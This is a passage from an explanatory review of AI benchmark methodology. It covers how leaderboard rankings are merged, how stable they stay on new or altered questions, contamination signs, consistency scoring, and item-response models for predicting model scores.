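The intervals are calculated as if the equation were correct, including its assumption that one number describes a model. Ho and colleagues say this assumption is false but defend it as a simple starting point. Their fit explained 71% of the variation in scores, on average, for benchmarks with more than 25 results. Its errors were not random. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get a low ECI even if they are very capable in their own field.

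The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without changing the questions. Some scores come from the models' developers, who may publish only flattering ones. Epoch adds scores from its own tests and from independent leaderboards to limit this bias.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises a different objection, that no measure of AI capability has equal units the way a thermometer does. Epoch treats a rise from 100 to 110 as equal to one from 140 to 150, but that depends on the assumed shape of the curve. This matters more for claims about the speed of progress than for rankings, since stretching the finished scale would not change the models' order.

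That order doesn't depend heavily on Epoch's choice of benchmarks. *Messier* (2026), a collection of results from AI agents, fitted a Rasch model to a different set of benchmarks and found a rank correlation of 0.84 with the ECI across 74 models. For mathematics alone, the correlation was also 0.84, across 63 models. Correlations across so many models are weak evidence about the order at the top.

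### Merging rankings as an election

Most leaderboards merge their results more simply. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares them to elections in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. Cardinal benchmarks average the scores, while ordinal benchmarks use only the order of the models on each task, usually by counting how often each model beats the others.

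Arrow's theorem, a result about voting from around 1950, applies to the ordinal kind. With at least three tasks and three models, no ordinal rule can do all of the following:

- Accept every possible combination of rankings.
- Put one model above another whenever every task does.
- Prevent any single task from dictating the result.
- Order two models only by how the tasks order those two.

Counting wins breaks the last condition, which explains why removing a low-ranked model could change HELM's leader. An example with five tasks shows how this happens:

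| Number of tasks | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |

Without C on the list, A beats B by three tasks to two and ranks first. With C included, A has three wins over B and three over C, for a total of six. B has two wins over A and five over C, for a total of seven, and ranks first. The order of A and B didn't change on any task, and C didn't come first on any of them. The ranking changes because C beats A on the two tasks where A loses to B, but never beats B.

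This reversal can happen only if the tasks rank models differently. If all five had ranked A above B, A would have beaten B and every model that B beat, so adding a new model could not have put B ahead. Zhang and Hardt measure this disagreement on a scale from 0, where all tasks give the same order, to 1, where the orders are unrelated. The example scores 0.72.

Averaging accuracies avoids this problem but makes the result depend on how widely scores vary on each task. Suppose A leads B by 2 points on each of the first three tasks and B leads A by 5 points on each of the last two, so B is ahead by 0.8 points on average. If half of the questions in the last two tasks had random answer keys, B should still lead on both, but by about 2.5 points instead of 5, and A would move ahead by 0.2 points overall.

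Zhang and Hardt searched for the irrelevant changes that would move models furthest in the rankings of seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks. Models moved further when a benchmark's tasks disagreed more. No benchmark had a better trade-off between diversity and stability than a straight line between two extremes, a set of identical tasks (perfectly stable) and a set of random rankings (perfectly diverse). These movements are worst cases, so ordinary additions to a leaderboard will usually move models less.

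Developers can also exploit the rule that merges task rankings into one. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats deliberately training a model on some of a leaderboard's datasets as manipulating the vote, because the training moves the model up those tasks' rankings and so can raise its overall rank.

### Several rankings for different users

If rankings differ between tasks or users for good reasons, merging them hides what a particular user needs to know. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, using about 89,000 votes from LMArena (now called Arena) that cover 52 models and 116 languages. They propose replacing the single ranking with a portfolio, a small set of rankings that together suit most voters.

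They first fit a Bradley–Terry ranking to each of many groups of votes, defined by features such as language, type of task and time. A ranking "covers" a vote if it gives the winning answer a high enough probability of winning. The basic algorithm repeatedly adds the ranking that covers the most uncovered votes, until the chosen rankings together cover the desired share. Five rankings covered more than 96% of the votes, while the global ranking covered 21% by the same standard.

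The contrast exaggerates the benefit to users. A vote counts as covered if any of the five rankings predicted it, and nobody has to say beforehand which one applies. By that standard, a very confident ranking and its exact reverse would together cover every vote without helping anyone choose a model. Moondra and colleagues also report that between two thirds and three quarters of decisive votes are cancelled by an opposite vote on the same pair of models. This is weak evidence of conflicting groups, because if all voters had the same 60% chance of preferring one model to another, 80% of their votes would cancel.

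Their results by language are more persuasive. Rankings for single languages or language families predicted votes in their own groups much more sharply than the global ranking did, while rankings by task type barely improved on it. Grok 4 was among the top five models overall but last of 52 for the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hebrew. Some groups had as few as 50 votes, so chance probably explains part of the sharpness. Even so, someone who works in Arabic has reason to look for an Arabic ranking based on many votes.

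Separate rankings by subject serve a similar purpose for tests with right and wrong answers. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the highest general ECI, 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra also set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index, but Fable led the software version by 167 to 164. Someone choosing between the two by overall ranking would therefore have picked the higher-scoring model for mathematics but the lower-scoring one for software.

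### Equal accuracy, different answers

*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) compared models' answers on MMLU-Pro and GPQA. Models with similar accuracy gave different answers on 16% to 66% of the MMLU-Pro questions and 17% to 65% of the GPQA questions. Among models with accuracy above 60%, the ranges were 16% to 38% on MMLU-Pro and 17% to 32% on GPQA.

These figures include questions that both models got wrong in different ways, so they overstate how often only one model was right. They are also lower than they would be if the models' errors were independent. In that case, two models that each answered 70% of ten-option questions correctly would disagree on about half of them, assuming their wrong answers were spread evenly across the incorrect options. The best models therefore share many of their successes and mistakes.

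The models chose their words without randomness, so Yang and Wang conclude that the differences are systematic. But without randomness, a model always gives the answer it prefers, even if only slightly, as in Miller's example of a temperature of zero. If one model gives the right option a 55% probability and another gives it 45%, they will disagree every time, despite being almost equally unsure. Some of the disagreement probably comes from such close calls.

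The pattern of errors can matter more than their number. In a simulation of a drug trial, Yang and Wang used three imaginary models to label patient records for side effects. The true effect of the drug was 1.0:

| Labelling model | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses side effects mainly in treated patients | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses side effects mainly in untreated patients | 93.8% | 1.43 |

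A leaderboard would rank the first model last, even though its estimate is the closest to the truth. The other two are almost equally accurate, but one estimate is too high and the other is too low.

Real data gave a similar result. Yang and Wang had eight models regrade pupils' essays from a trial of a reading programme, which had an effect of 0.44 according to human grades. All eight models' grades showed a positive effect, but the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. Grades from gpt-oss-120B had the highest correlation with the human grades, at 0.73, but gave only a modest estimate. Gemma 3 27B's estimate was closest to the human result, although its grades had a lower correlation of 0.65.

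## Does a ranking hold on new or altered questions?

To check whether a ranking holds on unseen questions, researchers write fresh questions or alter old ones, and run the same models again. Scores and order can then change separately, as in this example:

| Model | Old test | New test 1 | New test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 75% | 84% |
| B | 85% | 70% | 86% |
| C | 80% | 65% | 80% |

On the first new test, every model loses 15 points but their order stays the same, so tau is 1. On the second, the average score falls by less than 2 points, but A and B swap places and tau is 0.33. The drop in scores matters to someone who needs to know how often a model will be right, and the change in order matters to someone choosing between models.

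### The ImageNet replication

The best-known experiment of this kind tested image classifiers. Developers had spent almost a decade tuning them against the same test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and many researchers suspected that this had inflated the scores. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019) built a new test set of 10,000 images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website and period, and gave paid workers similar instructions for checking the labels. They then ran more than 60 classifiers on the new images.

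Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 points, but the order barely changed. The classifier in first place dropped from 82.9% to 72.2% and came third, while the one in fourth place came first. AlexNet, a much older network, stayed 64th. A straight line described the results well:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2$$

To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the fall into three parts. Let *A* be accuracy, *S* and *S′* the old and new test sets, and *D* and *D′* the populations of images behind them:

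$$A_S - A_{S'} = \underbrace{(A_S - A_D)}_{\text{adaptivity}} + \underbrace{(A_D - A_{D'})}_{\text{distribution}} + \underbrace{(A_{D'} - A_{S'})}_{\text{sampling}}$$

The gap between a classifier's accuracy on the old images and on the new ones has three parts: the advantage developers gain by tuning to particular test images, the difference in difficulty between the populations the two sets were drawn from, and luck in drawing the new images. With 10,000 images, luck accounts for about one percentage point at most. If tuning had been the main cause, later classifiers should have gained more on the old images than on the new ones, but they gained less. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute the gap to the difference in difficulty.

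A further experiment supports them. When they chose the images whose labels the workers had confirmed most often, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test. When they instead chose images to match the original test's confirmation rates, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower. Both sets contained only correctly labelled photographs, and in both, the classifiers' accuracy rose linearly with their accuracy on the original test. Tuning could still have inflated every classifier's original score by the same amount, which this experiment can't detect.

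### Why the order can survive, and when it might not

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how accuracy can fall without disturbing the order. Suppose the difficulty of the images in a test is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ². A classifier with skill *s* then has an accuracy of

$$\Phi\left(\frac{s - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}\right)$$

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Greater skill means higher accuracy whatever the values of μ and σ, so a harder test can't change the true order.

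For example, suppose σ is 1 and two classifiers have skills of 1.5 and 1.2. If the average difficulty rises from 0 to 0.5, the stronger classifier's accuracy falls from 86% to 76% and the weaker one's falls from 80% to 69%. The weaker classifier loses more accuracy, as weaker classifiers did on ImageNet.

The argument depends on each competitor having one skill that works equally well on both tests. Suppose the weaker one has memorised some of the old questions, which adds 0.4 to its effective skill on the old test only. It then scores 87% on the old test and leads by about a point, but trails by 7 points on the new one.

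Overfitting to a test is a greater danger for language models. Recht and colleagues suggest that the classifiers may have avoided it because they were all trained on one fixed set of images by similar methods. Developers of language models each gather their own training data, much of it from the web, where test questions and answers circulate. The ImageNet result is good evidence that a ranking can stay reliable after years of competition on one test, but it is weak evidence about models that may have been trained on the test questions.

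### New questions written to match GSM8K

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) applied the ImageNet design to language models. A team at Scale AI had people write 1,205 problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from a language model. The team matched the new problems to GSM8K in number of steps and size of answers, and kept the new set, GSM1k, private.

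Two checks suggest that the new problems closely matched the old ones. People trying to spot the one new problem among five succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, they solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones, so the new ones were probably not harder.

Some models lost up to 8 points, while the leading ones lost little or nothing. The standard error of the difference is just under 2 points for a model that solves three quarters of the problems, so sampling error can't plausibly explain the largest losses. Losses clustered by model family. Nearly every version of Microsoft's Phi and most of Mistral's models did worse on the new problems, while several Claude models did slightly better.

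Unequal losses like these can change a ranking. A model that loses 8 points falls below any rival that lost none and had trailed it by less than 8. But the models with large losses could still solve new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points and still solved more than half of them, about as many as a Llama 2 model 25 times its size.

These results are for models available in mid-2024. The best of them already scored above 95% on GSM8K, so newer tests are needed to check whether these results hold for current models.

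### The same questions with different numbers

Writing new problems by hand is slow. A faster method is to turn each old problem into a template, then have a program fill in new names or numbers and calculate the answer. GSM-Symbolic, a 2025 study by Mirzadeh and colleagues, did this for GSM8K in English and found that scores varied considerably between versions of the same problems.

In *Benchmarking LLMs’ Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions*, Hong, Wu and colleagues used harder problems. Their benchmark, RV-Bench, includes 115 problems from MATH with five new versions of each, and they tested 33 models on both the originals and the 575 variants.

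In *MGSM-Pro*, Xu, Uemura and colleagues (2026) extended the method to nine languages, including English, Chinese, Igbo and Twi. They made templates from 248 grade-school problems and tested 18 models, some much newer than those in RV-Bench. Some versions changed only the numbers, while others also changed the names and added an irrelevant sentence.

Both papers print enough scores to calculate how well the old and new rankings agree:

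| Comparison with the original questions | Models | Fall in accuracy, points | Pairs reversed | Tau-b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RV-Bench, new numbers | 33 | 4.5 to 15.1 | 26 of 528 | 0.89 |
| RV-Bench, the 12 best on the originals | 12 | 4.5 to 15.1 | 12 of 66 | 0.58 |
| MGSM-Pro, new numbers | 10 | 3.3 to 13.6 | 7 of 45 | 0.67 |
| MGSM-Pro, new names, numbers and an irrelevant sentence | 18 | 6.1 to 27.6 | 14 of 153 | 0.82 |

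Every model's score fell in every row, but most pairs of models kept their order. On RV-Bench, the relation between old and new scores resembles the one for ImageNet, with a slope of about 1.12.

The agreement is much weaker among the top models. Ten of the 12 best models on RV-Bench's original questions were within five correct answers of one another, so a little luck on either set could reorder them.

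The main change in the MGSM-Pro ranking was a drop by Gemini 2.5 Flash that luck can't explain. It ranked second of ten models on the original questions and seventh when only the numbers in the questions changed. It is in five of the seven pairs of models that switched order. In an error analysis, it made arithmetic mistakes on 14.8% of the altered English questions, compared with 4.0% for DeepSeek V3.

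The test settings may be partly responsible. Xu, Uemura and colleagues turned off extended reasoning where they could, including for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-OSS 120B don't allow this, so they ran on their lowest reasoning setting, and they lost only 4 to 6 points when the numbers in the questions changed. Gemini 2.5 Flash might therefore lose fewer points with reasoning turned on.

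The rankings also varied with the language of the questions. On altered questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked third of 18 in the five languages with little training text and twelfth in the four with a lot. GPT-OSS 120B ranked ninth in the first group and third in the second.

### How many versions are enough?

Xu, Uemura and colleagues argue that a ranking based on one version of each question is unstable and recommend averaging over at least five versions. Their evidence is that Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from third to seventh of the 18 models, and that four of the top ten changed places when the average covered five versions instead of three. Averaging over ten versions instead of five changed almost nothing.

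The fall to seventh only weakly supports this recommendation, because the original questions differ from the altered ones in kind as well as in number. Averaging three versions reverses the order of 14 pairs of models relative to the original ranking, and averaging five or ten reverses about as many. If the original ranking were just an unlucky draw, other single versions would sometimes rank the models similarly. The published comparison doesn't test this, but a persistent difference between original and altered questions explains the pattern better than chance does.

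The ranking on altered questions changes little after three versions. Of 153 pairs of models, two switched order when the number of versions rose from three to five, and one switched when it rose from five to ten. That last pair, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-OSS 120B, had averages 0.1 points apart.

Xu, Uemura and colleagues also point out that the 95% intervals were about twice as wide with three versions as with five. Most of this difference arises because the usual formula widens the intervals a lot when only three results are available to estimate the spread. Going from three versions to five reduces the standard error by only about 23%.

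The widths imply that a model's score varies between versions with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. Averaging five versions reduces this to about 0.7, which helps to rank models two points apart but is unnecessary for models ten points apart.

Rewording a question can also change whether a model answers it correctly. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested four models on the same questions in seven equivalent wordings, with five answers to each wording. In 11 of 12 model-benchmark combinations, two answers differed in correctness more often when they came from different wordings than from the same one. For Qwen3 8B on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the rates were 17.2% for different wordings and 6.6% for the same wording. Repeating one wording many times would miss most of this variation.

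### Competitions held after a model's release

Altered questions keep the structure of the old ones, so a model that learned a solution method from the originals can still use it. MathArena instead uses entirely new problems from mathematics competitions, which a model completed before the competition can't have trained on.

However, this protection depends on when a model was trained. AIME 2025 was new to the models of early 2025 but not to those trained in 2026. If a leaderboard includes both, the later models may score higher because their training data contained the questions, even if they are no better at mathematics.

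A change in score between two competitions is also hard to interpret, because the competitions aren't matched for difficulty and scores on so few problems are noisy. Models scored lower on CMIMC than on AIME, for example, perhaps only because CMIMC's problems are harder.

Tau-b between the four MathArena competitions compared earlier ranged from 0.22 to 0.52, far below the 0.89 for RV-Bench's full list. RV-Bench's figure drops to 0.58 for its best twelve models, so much of the gap comes from comparing strong models with one another. The competitions also differ in content, whereas RV-Bench repeats the same 115 problems with different numbers.

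### Signs of contamination

Scores can fall on new questions because models memorised the old ones, because the new ones are harder, or by chance, although a fall is often taken as proof of memorisation. Comparing the falls across models helps to separate these causes, but not cleanly.

If the new questions are harder, all models' scores should fall, usually more for weaker models, and the order should mostly hold. The RV-Bench results fit this pattern, but memorisation that affects every model equally would also produce it. If all models had memorised the same tenth of a test, a model that could otherwise solve 90% of it would gain 1 point and one that could solve 30% would gain 7. Both would lose those points on new questions, and their order would not change.

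For the other half of RV-Bench, Hong and colleagues rewrote 115 problems from LeetCode, a site for practising programming, as mathematics questions that models were unlikely to have seen in that form. Replacing the numbers in these questions lowered accuracy by an average of 9.8 points, almost the same as the 9.9 points for the well-known MATH problems. If memory of the published wording were the main cause, accuracy should have fallen less on the rewritten problems.

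Some of the variants are probably harder. One original question uses a right triangle with shorter sides of 10 and 24, which give a hypotenuse of 26. Random replacements such as 16 and 10 give the square root of 356, which isn't a whole number. Hong and colleagues report that calculation errors did not rise significantly, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Faulty templates could also explain some of the errors on variants. DeepSeek-R1 solved all 115 MATH originals but got 43 of the 575 variants wrong. At least 28 of those errors came from seven problems on which it failed at least four of the five variants. OpenAI's o3-mini also had seven such problems. If they are the same seven, mistakes in the templates or answer keys are a more likely cause than both models having memorised exactly those originals.

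Contamination is more plausible when models with the same score on the original questions drop by different amounts on the variants. Qwen2.5-Math 7B and the general-purpose Qwen2.5 72B both scored 87.8% on the originals, but the 7B model lost 15.1 points on the variants and the 72B model lost 6.8. The smaller model may have seen more of the originals in training, learned a narrower skill, or been lucky on the originals.

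The most direct evidence comes from GSM1k. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it has seen in training, so Zhang, Da and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the GSM8K test questions. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger falls in accuracy from GSM8K to GSM1k, with a rank correlation (rho) of 0.36 and a *p*-value of 0.03. The abstract presents 0.36 as the square of the coefficient, but the reported Kendall's tau of 0.29 fits an unsquared value better.

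Several models break the pattern. Math-Shepherd, a Mistral model with extra training on step-by-step solutions, had one of the largest drops in score but assigned the test questions relatively low probability. The Llemma models assigned them high probability, yet their scores hardly dropped, although their developers had found a few GSM8K questions in the training data. Zhang, Da and colleagues conclude that some developers may have overfitted their models without training on the test questions, by collecting similar problems or keeping whichever version of a model scored best. This is the "training on the test task" discussed earlier, which can change a ranking just as contamination can.

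The leading models' small losses also have two possible explanations. Their developers may have removed test questions from the training data more carefully, or the models may reason well enough that having seen the answers makes little difference. Zhang, Da and colleagues favour the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of overfitting, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

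Templates allow a more precise test than any of these. A model that gives the original answer to an altered question has probably memorized that answer, whereas an ordinary arithmetic mistake will usually produce some other number. Counting the two kinds of error would show more about memorization than the size of the drop in score.

### Being right every time

A ranking can also change when the scoring rule requires consistency. Suppose model X has a 97.5% chance of answering each question correctly, while model Y always solves 96% of the questions and never solves the rest. X has the higher accuracy. But if a question counts only when a model gets it right four times in a row, X's score drops to about 90% and Y's stays at 96%.

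*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied a rule of this kind to questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. Its 544 prompts form 136 families of four close variants. The Google team ran 18 recent models on the prompts.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when a family of prompts counted only if the model was consistently right across repeated tries and variants. When one correct answer in four tries was enough, all five scored 100%, so this measure could not rank them.

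Requiring consistency widens the range of the leaders' scores from about 2 points to 12, from 80.5% to 92.4%. These ranges don't show whether the order changed. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led on the strict measure, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. With 136 families, a score near 90% has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so models with close scores may still be tied.

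Ranking RV-Bench's 33 models by how often they solved all five variants of a MATH problem, instead of by average accuracy on the variants, reverses 25 of the 528 pairs and gives a tau-b of 0.90 between the two rankings. Replacing the original numbers changed the order about as much. OpenAI's o1-preview led Qwen2.5 3B by 8 points in average accuracy but solved all five variants less often, 42.6% of the time against 43.5%.

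Repeating a test can also change how newer models compare. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), the first-run scores of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol on 25 engineering problems were too close to separate reliably. But Astra solved all 25 problems in all three runs, while Sol solved only 16 of them in all three. On another part of the test, models had to reject 30 problems with a hidden flaw. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of them in three runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rejected 28, 29 and 28, so Sonnet ranked higher in the first run and Opus in the last.

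The way Kelly and colleagues chose their questions limits what can be concluded from the ranking on Humanity's First Exam. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five models (two Gemini, two Claude and one from OpenAI) failed it at least once in four tries. If models from the same company share weaknesses, this selection may have made the test slightly harder for Google's and Anthropic's later models. It also made failure rates higher than they would be on easy questions chosen at random.

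Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the ranking depends heavily on how well models read images. A ranking on the text questions alone would be more useful to a buyer who needs consistent answers about text.

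## How well can results on unseen questions and tasks be predicted?

To test predictive validity, researchers fit a statistical model to some results and use it to predict others that they held back. They can predict a single answer, a language model's average score, or which of two language models will score higher. A method can do well at one of these and badly at another.

### Measures of a forecast

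For a single answer, the forecast is a probability *p* that the model will be right. If *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, two common measures of error over *n* answers are

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum (p-y)^2 \qquad \text{log-loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum \left[y\ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\right]$$

Lower is better for both the Brier score and log-loss, but log-loss penalizes confident errors more heavily. If an answer turns out to be wrong, raising the forecast probability that it is correct from 0.90 to 0.99 increases the Brier score from 0.81 to 0.98 but doubles the log-loss from 2.3 to 4.6.

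AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so it can be high even if all of them are far too low.

The usual measure of accuracy for forecasts of average scores is the mean absolute error, which is the average distance in percentage points between the forecast and the result. For forecasts of which model in a pair will score higher, the usual measure is the share of pairs put in the right order.

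Suppose a new test has 50 easy and 50 hard questions. Model A solves 46 of the easy ones and 6 of the hard ones, while model B solves 44 and 4, so A wins by 52% to 48%. Three people forecast every answer before the test:

| What the forecaster knows | Forecasts | Brier score | AUC | Error in the two scores | Order of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which questions are easy | 90% on easy questions, 10% on hard ones | 0.09 | 0.90 | 2 points | Tied |
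| Each model's overall score | 52% for A, 48% for B | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0 points | Right |
| Only that A is better | 30% for A, 20% for B | 0.31 | 0.52 | 25 points | Right |

The person who knows which questions are easy predicts individual answers far more accurately than the others but can't tell which model will score higher. The person who knows only that model A is better ranks the models correctly, even though their score predictions are off by 25 points.

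AUC can also hide this difference, because it depends on which answers the analyst compares. Predicting from question difficulty alone gives an AUC of 0.90 when comparing one model's answers to different questions, but only 0.5 when comparing different models' answers to the same question.

### Predicting results on model-written questions

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, cited earlier for its agreement with mathematics competitions, also tested how well its scores predict results. Eight models each wrote one question and answer in each of 44 areas of mathematics. Of these 352 questions, 271 remained after the other models checked the questions and answers for faults. Each model then tried the remaining questions written by the others, making 1,897 attempts in total. An attempt succeeded if nobody could establish an error in it, and 64.6% of attempts succeeded.

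The statistical model is a version of the Rasch model that splits a question's difficulty in two:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_b - \alpha_a - \delta_{a,i})}}$$

Here β is the strength of the answering model, α is the average difficulty of the questions that author *a* writes, and δ is how much harder or easier question *i* is than that author's average. The researchers divided the data into five parts and predicted each part from the other four (five-fold validation).

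| Measure | Same forecast of 64.6% for every attempt | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts on the right side of 50% | 64.6% | 92.2% |
| Brier score | 0.229 | 0.061 |
| Log-loss | 0.650 | 0.208 |

The paper describes the test as predicting outcomes on unseen questions, which implies that all attempts at a question were in the same part. It doesn't explain how difficulty was set for held-out questions. With no attempts at a question, the natural choice is to set δ to zero and use the author's average. If attempts at the same question were split across parts, the model would have been fitted with some information about that question's difficulty, and the task would have been easier.

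Much of the improvement probably comes from the choice of models. GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale answered between 97% and 99% of questions correctly, as judged by a stronger model. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Phi-4 and Llama 4 Maverick answered between 16% and 45% correctly. Judging by these rates, predicting success for the four strong models and failure for the four weak ones, regardless of the question, would have been right about 82% of the time. That baseline is harder to beat than 64.6%, and the fitted model beats it by about 10 points.

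The 92.2% is of little use for choosing among the four strong models. Predicting that all four always succeed would be right about 97% of the time but wouldn't rank them.

The gap between the two groups also affects the correlations with other benchmarks. Spearman's rho between the models' strengths and their scores was 0.85 for AIME 2025, 0.83 for BrUMO and 0.82 for HMMT. If a ranking put the four strong models above the four weak ones but ordered each group at random, rho would average 0.76 and tau 0.57. The published 95% intervals for both measures include these values in all three competitions. The results are therefore good evidence that the method can distinguish GPT-5.2 from GPT-3.5, but only weak evidence that it can order models of similar strength.

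### Several abilities instead of one

*Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that one- and two-parameter IRT models can only predict the same ranking of language models on every new set of questions, because they give a language model with higher ability a higher chance of success on every item. Real rankings can differ between benchmarks. For example, MATH-500 and OlympiadBench put Qwen2.5 7B and DeepSeek's 7B distill model in opposite orders.

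Multidimensional IRT avoids this limit. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, used a version with one general ability that matters for every question and further abilities that matter for some:

$$P(Y_{ij}=1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j\left(\theta_{i0} + \sum_k \lambda_{jk}\theta_{ik} - b_j\right)}}$$

The general ability of model *i* is θ<sub>*i*0</sub>, its other abilities are θ<sub>*ik*</sub>, and the loading λ<sub>*jk*</sub> measures how much question *j* depends on ability *k*. Difficulty *b* and discrimination *a* mean the same as before.

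Suppose models A and B both have a general ability of 0, but A has an extra mathematical ability of 1 and B has an extra verbal ability of 1. On a question with a difficulty of 0, a discrimination of 1 and a loading of 1 on mathematics alone, A has a 73% chance of answering correctly and B has a 50% chance. If the loading is on verbal ability instead, the chances swap. The formula can therefore predict that the ranking of two models will reverse on a different kind of test.

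### A dataset with no missing answers

To fit such a formula, Krumdick's team needed answers from many models to the same varied questions. They built the Wide-scale Item Level Dataset (WILD), which contains the answers of 65 models from 26 organisations to 109,564 questions. The questions come from 27 benchmarks and form 163 tasks, such as the algebra part of MATH or the law part of MMLU-Pro. One component accounts for almost 70% of the variance between models, but a parallel analysis kept three components, so the main version of the method uses three abilities.

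Krumdick and colleagues divided the 65 models at random into 55 for fitting and 10 to treat as new, and repeated this 20 times. In the main test, each new model answered a few questions from 16 tasks. The method then forecast its accuracy on 112 other tasks, and the researchers compared each forecast with the model's actual accuracy on 128 questions from that task.

### Choosing the next question

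The method picks questions for each new model one at a time. With a single ability, an answer's value for estimating that ability is its Fisher information,

$$I = a^2\,p(1-p)$$

where *p* is the model's estimated chance of success. Information is highest when *p* is one half, since an answer that everyone expected teaches little. With a discrimination of 1, a question that the model has a 50% chance of solving provides 0.25 units of information, compared with 0.09 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%. Doubling the discrimination quadruples the information.

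An adaptive test starts by assuming that the new model has average ability. It selects the most informative question, updates its estimate of the model's ability after the answer, and repeats, so a model that keeps answering correctly gets harder questions.

When a method estimates several abilities, a question can be informative about one that is irrelevant to the target tasks. For example, a precise estimate of verbal ability is useless if every target task is mathematical. Krumdick and colleagues therefore choose the question that should most reduce the uncertainty of the forecasts on the target tasks, a rule statisticians call V-optimality.

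After 16 questions, the forecasts for the 112 tasks were off by less than 7 points on average, and after 128 questions by less than 6. Even a forecast equal to the model's true accuracy would have been off by about 3 points, because each target score came from only 128 questions.

Questions also differ in cost. For GPT-4o, an average question from a task about faulty tables cost 60 times as much as one from MMLU's test on world religions. Choosing questions by their information divided by their expected length reduced the text needed to reach an error of 7 points from 141,000 tokens to 22,000. Choosing the cheapest questions worked much worse, because many of them provided little information about ability.

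### How much do the simple methods lose?

When the aim is only to shorten a single benchmark, simpler methods come close. The table gives the average error in points when both the sampled and the target questions come from one task:

| Method | 2 questions | 16 questions | 128 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the sampled answers, adjusted | 15.2 | 8.5 | 4.1 |
| Linear regression | 10.2 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
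| Rasch model | 11.8 | 6.9 | 3.5 |
| Two-parameter IRT | 8.9 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Multidimensional IRT | 8.5 | 5.5 | 3.4 |

The adjustment in the first row moves a model's score on a small sample towards other models' average on the task, as if the model had answered five extra questions at that average rate. If a model solves 12 of 16 questions where others average 60%, the estimate is (12 + 3)/21, or 71%, instead of 75%. At 128 questions, this simple average is within a point of the most complex method. Estimating several abilities per model is hardly better than estimating one, whatever the number of questions, which is unsurprising when all the questions test the same thing.

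Predicting performance on other tasks is harder. Modeling several abilities instead of one helps here, but only with enough data. With 16 questions, one-dimensional and multidimensional IRT had similar errors overall, although the multidimensional version did much better on MATH and the one-dimensional version did better on SQuAD, a reading test. With 128 questions, the multidimensional version had the lower error on every task. The low error after 16 questions therefore comes more from choosing informative questions than from the number of abilities modeled.

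Linear regression overtook multidimensional IRT at 1,024 questions. It has the advantage of fitting a separate equation for each target task. Someone who can use a thousand questions and knows which tasks matter may not need IRT.

### What "held out" means

The 112 tasks were new only to the 10 test models. The 55 models used for fitting had answered every question in them, so Krumdick's method already had each question's difficulty, discrimination and loadings. The result shows that a developer can estimate a new model's scores on existing tests without running them all, but not that anyone can forecast scores on a test no model has taken, which is closer to what a buyer needs.

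The study also did not measure whether its forecasts put models in the right order. Suppose forecast errors are normally distributed, independent between models, and 7 points in size on average. If two models' scores on a task differ by 5 points, the forecasts would order them correctly only 66% of the time. This rises to 79% for a gap of 10 points and 95% for a gap of 20.

The real figures could be better. If a task is harder than expected for every new model, the shared error doesn't affect their order. Errors on single tasks also partly cancel when a ranking averages over 112 tasks. Pairwise accuracy would have shown whether the real figures are better, and it can be calculated from public data.

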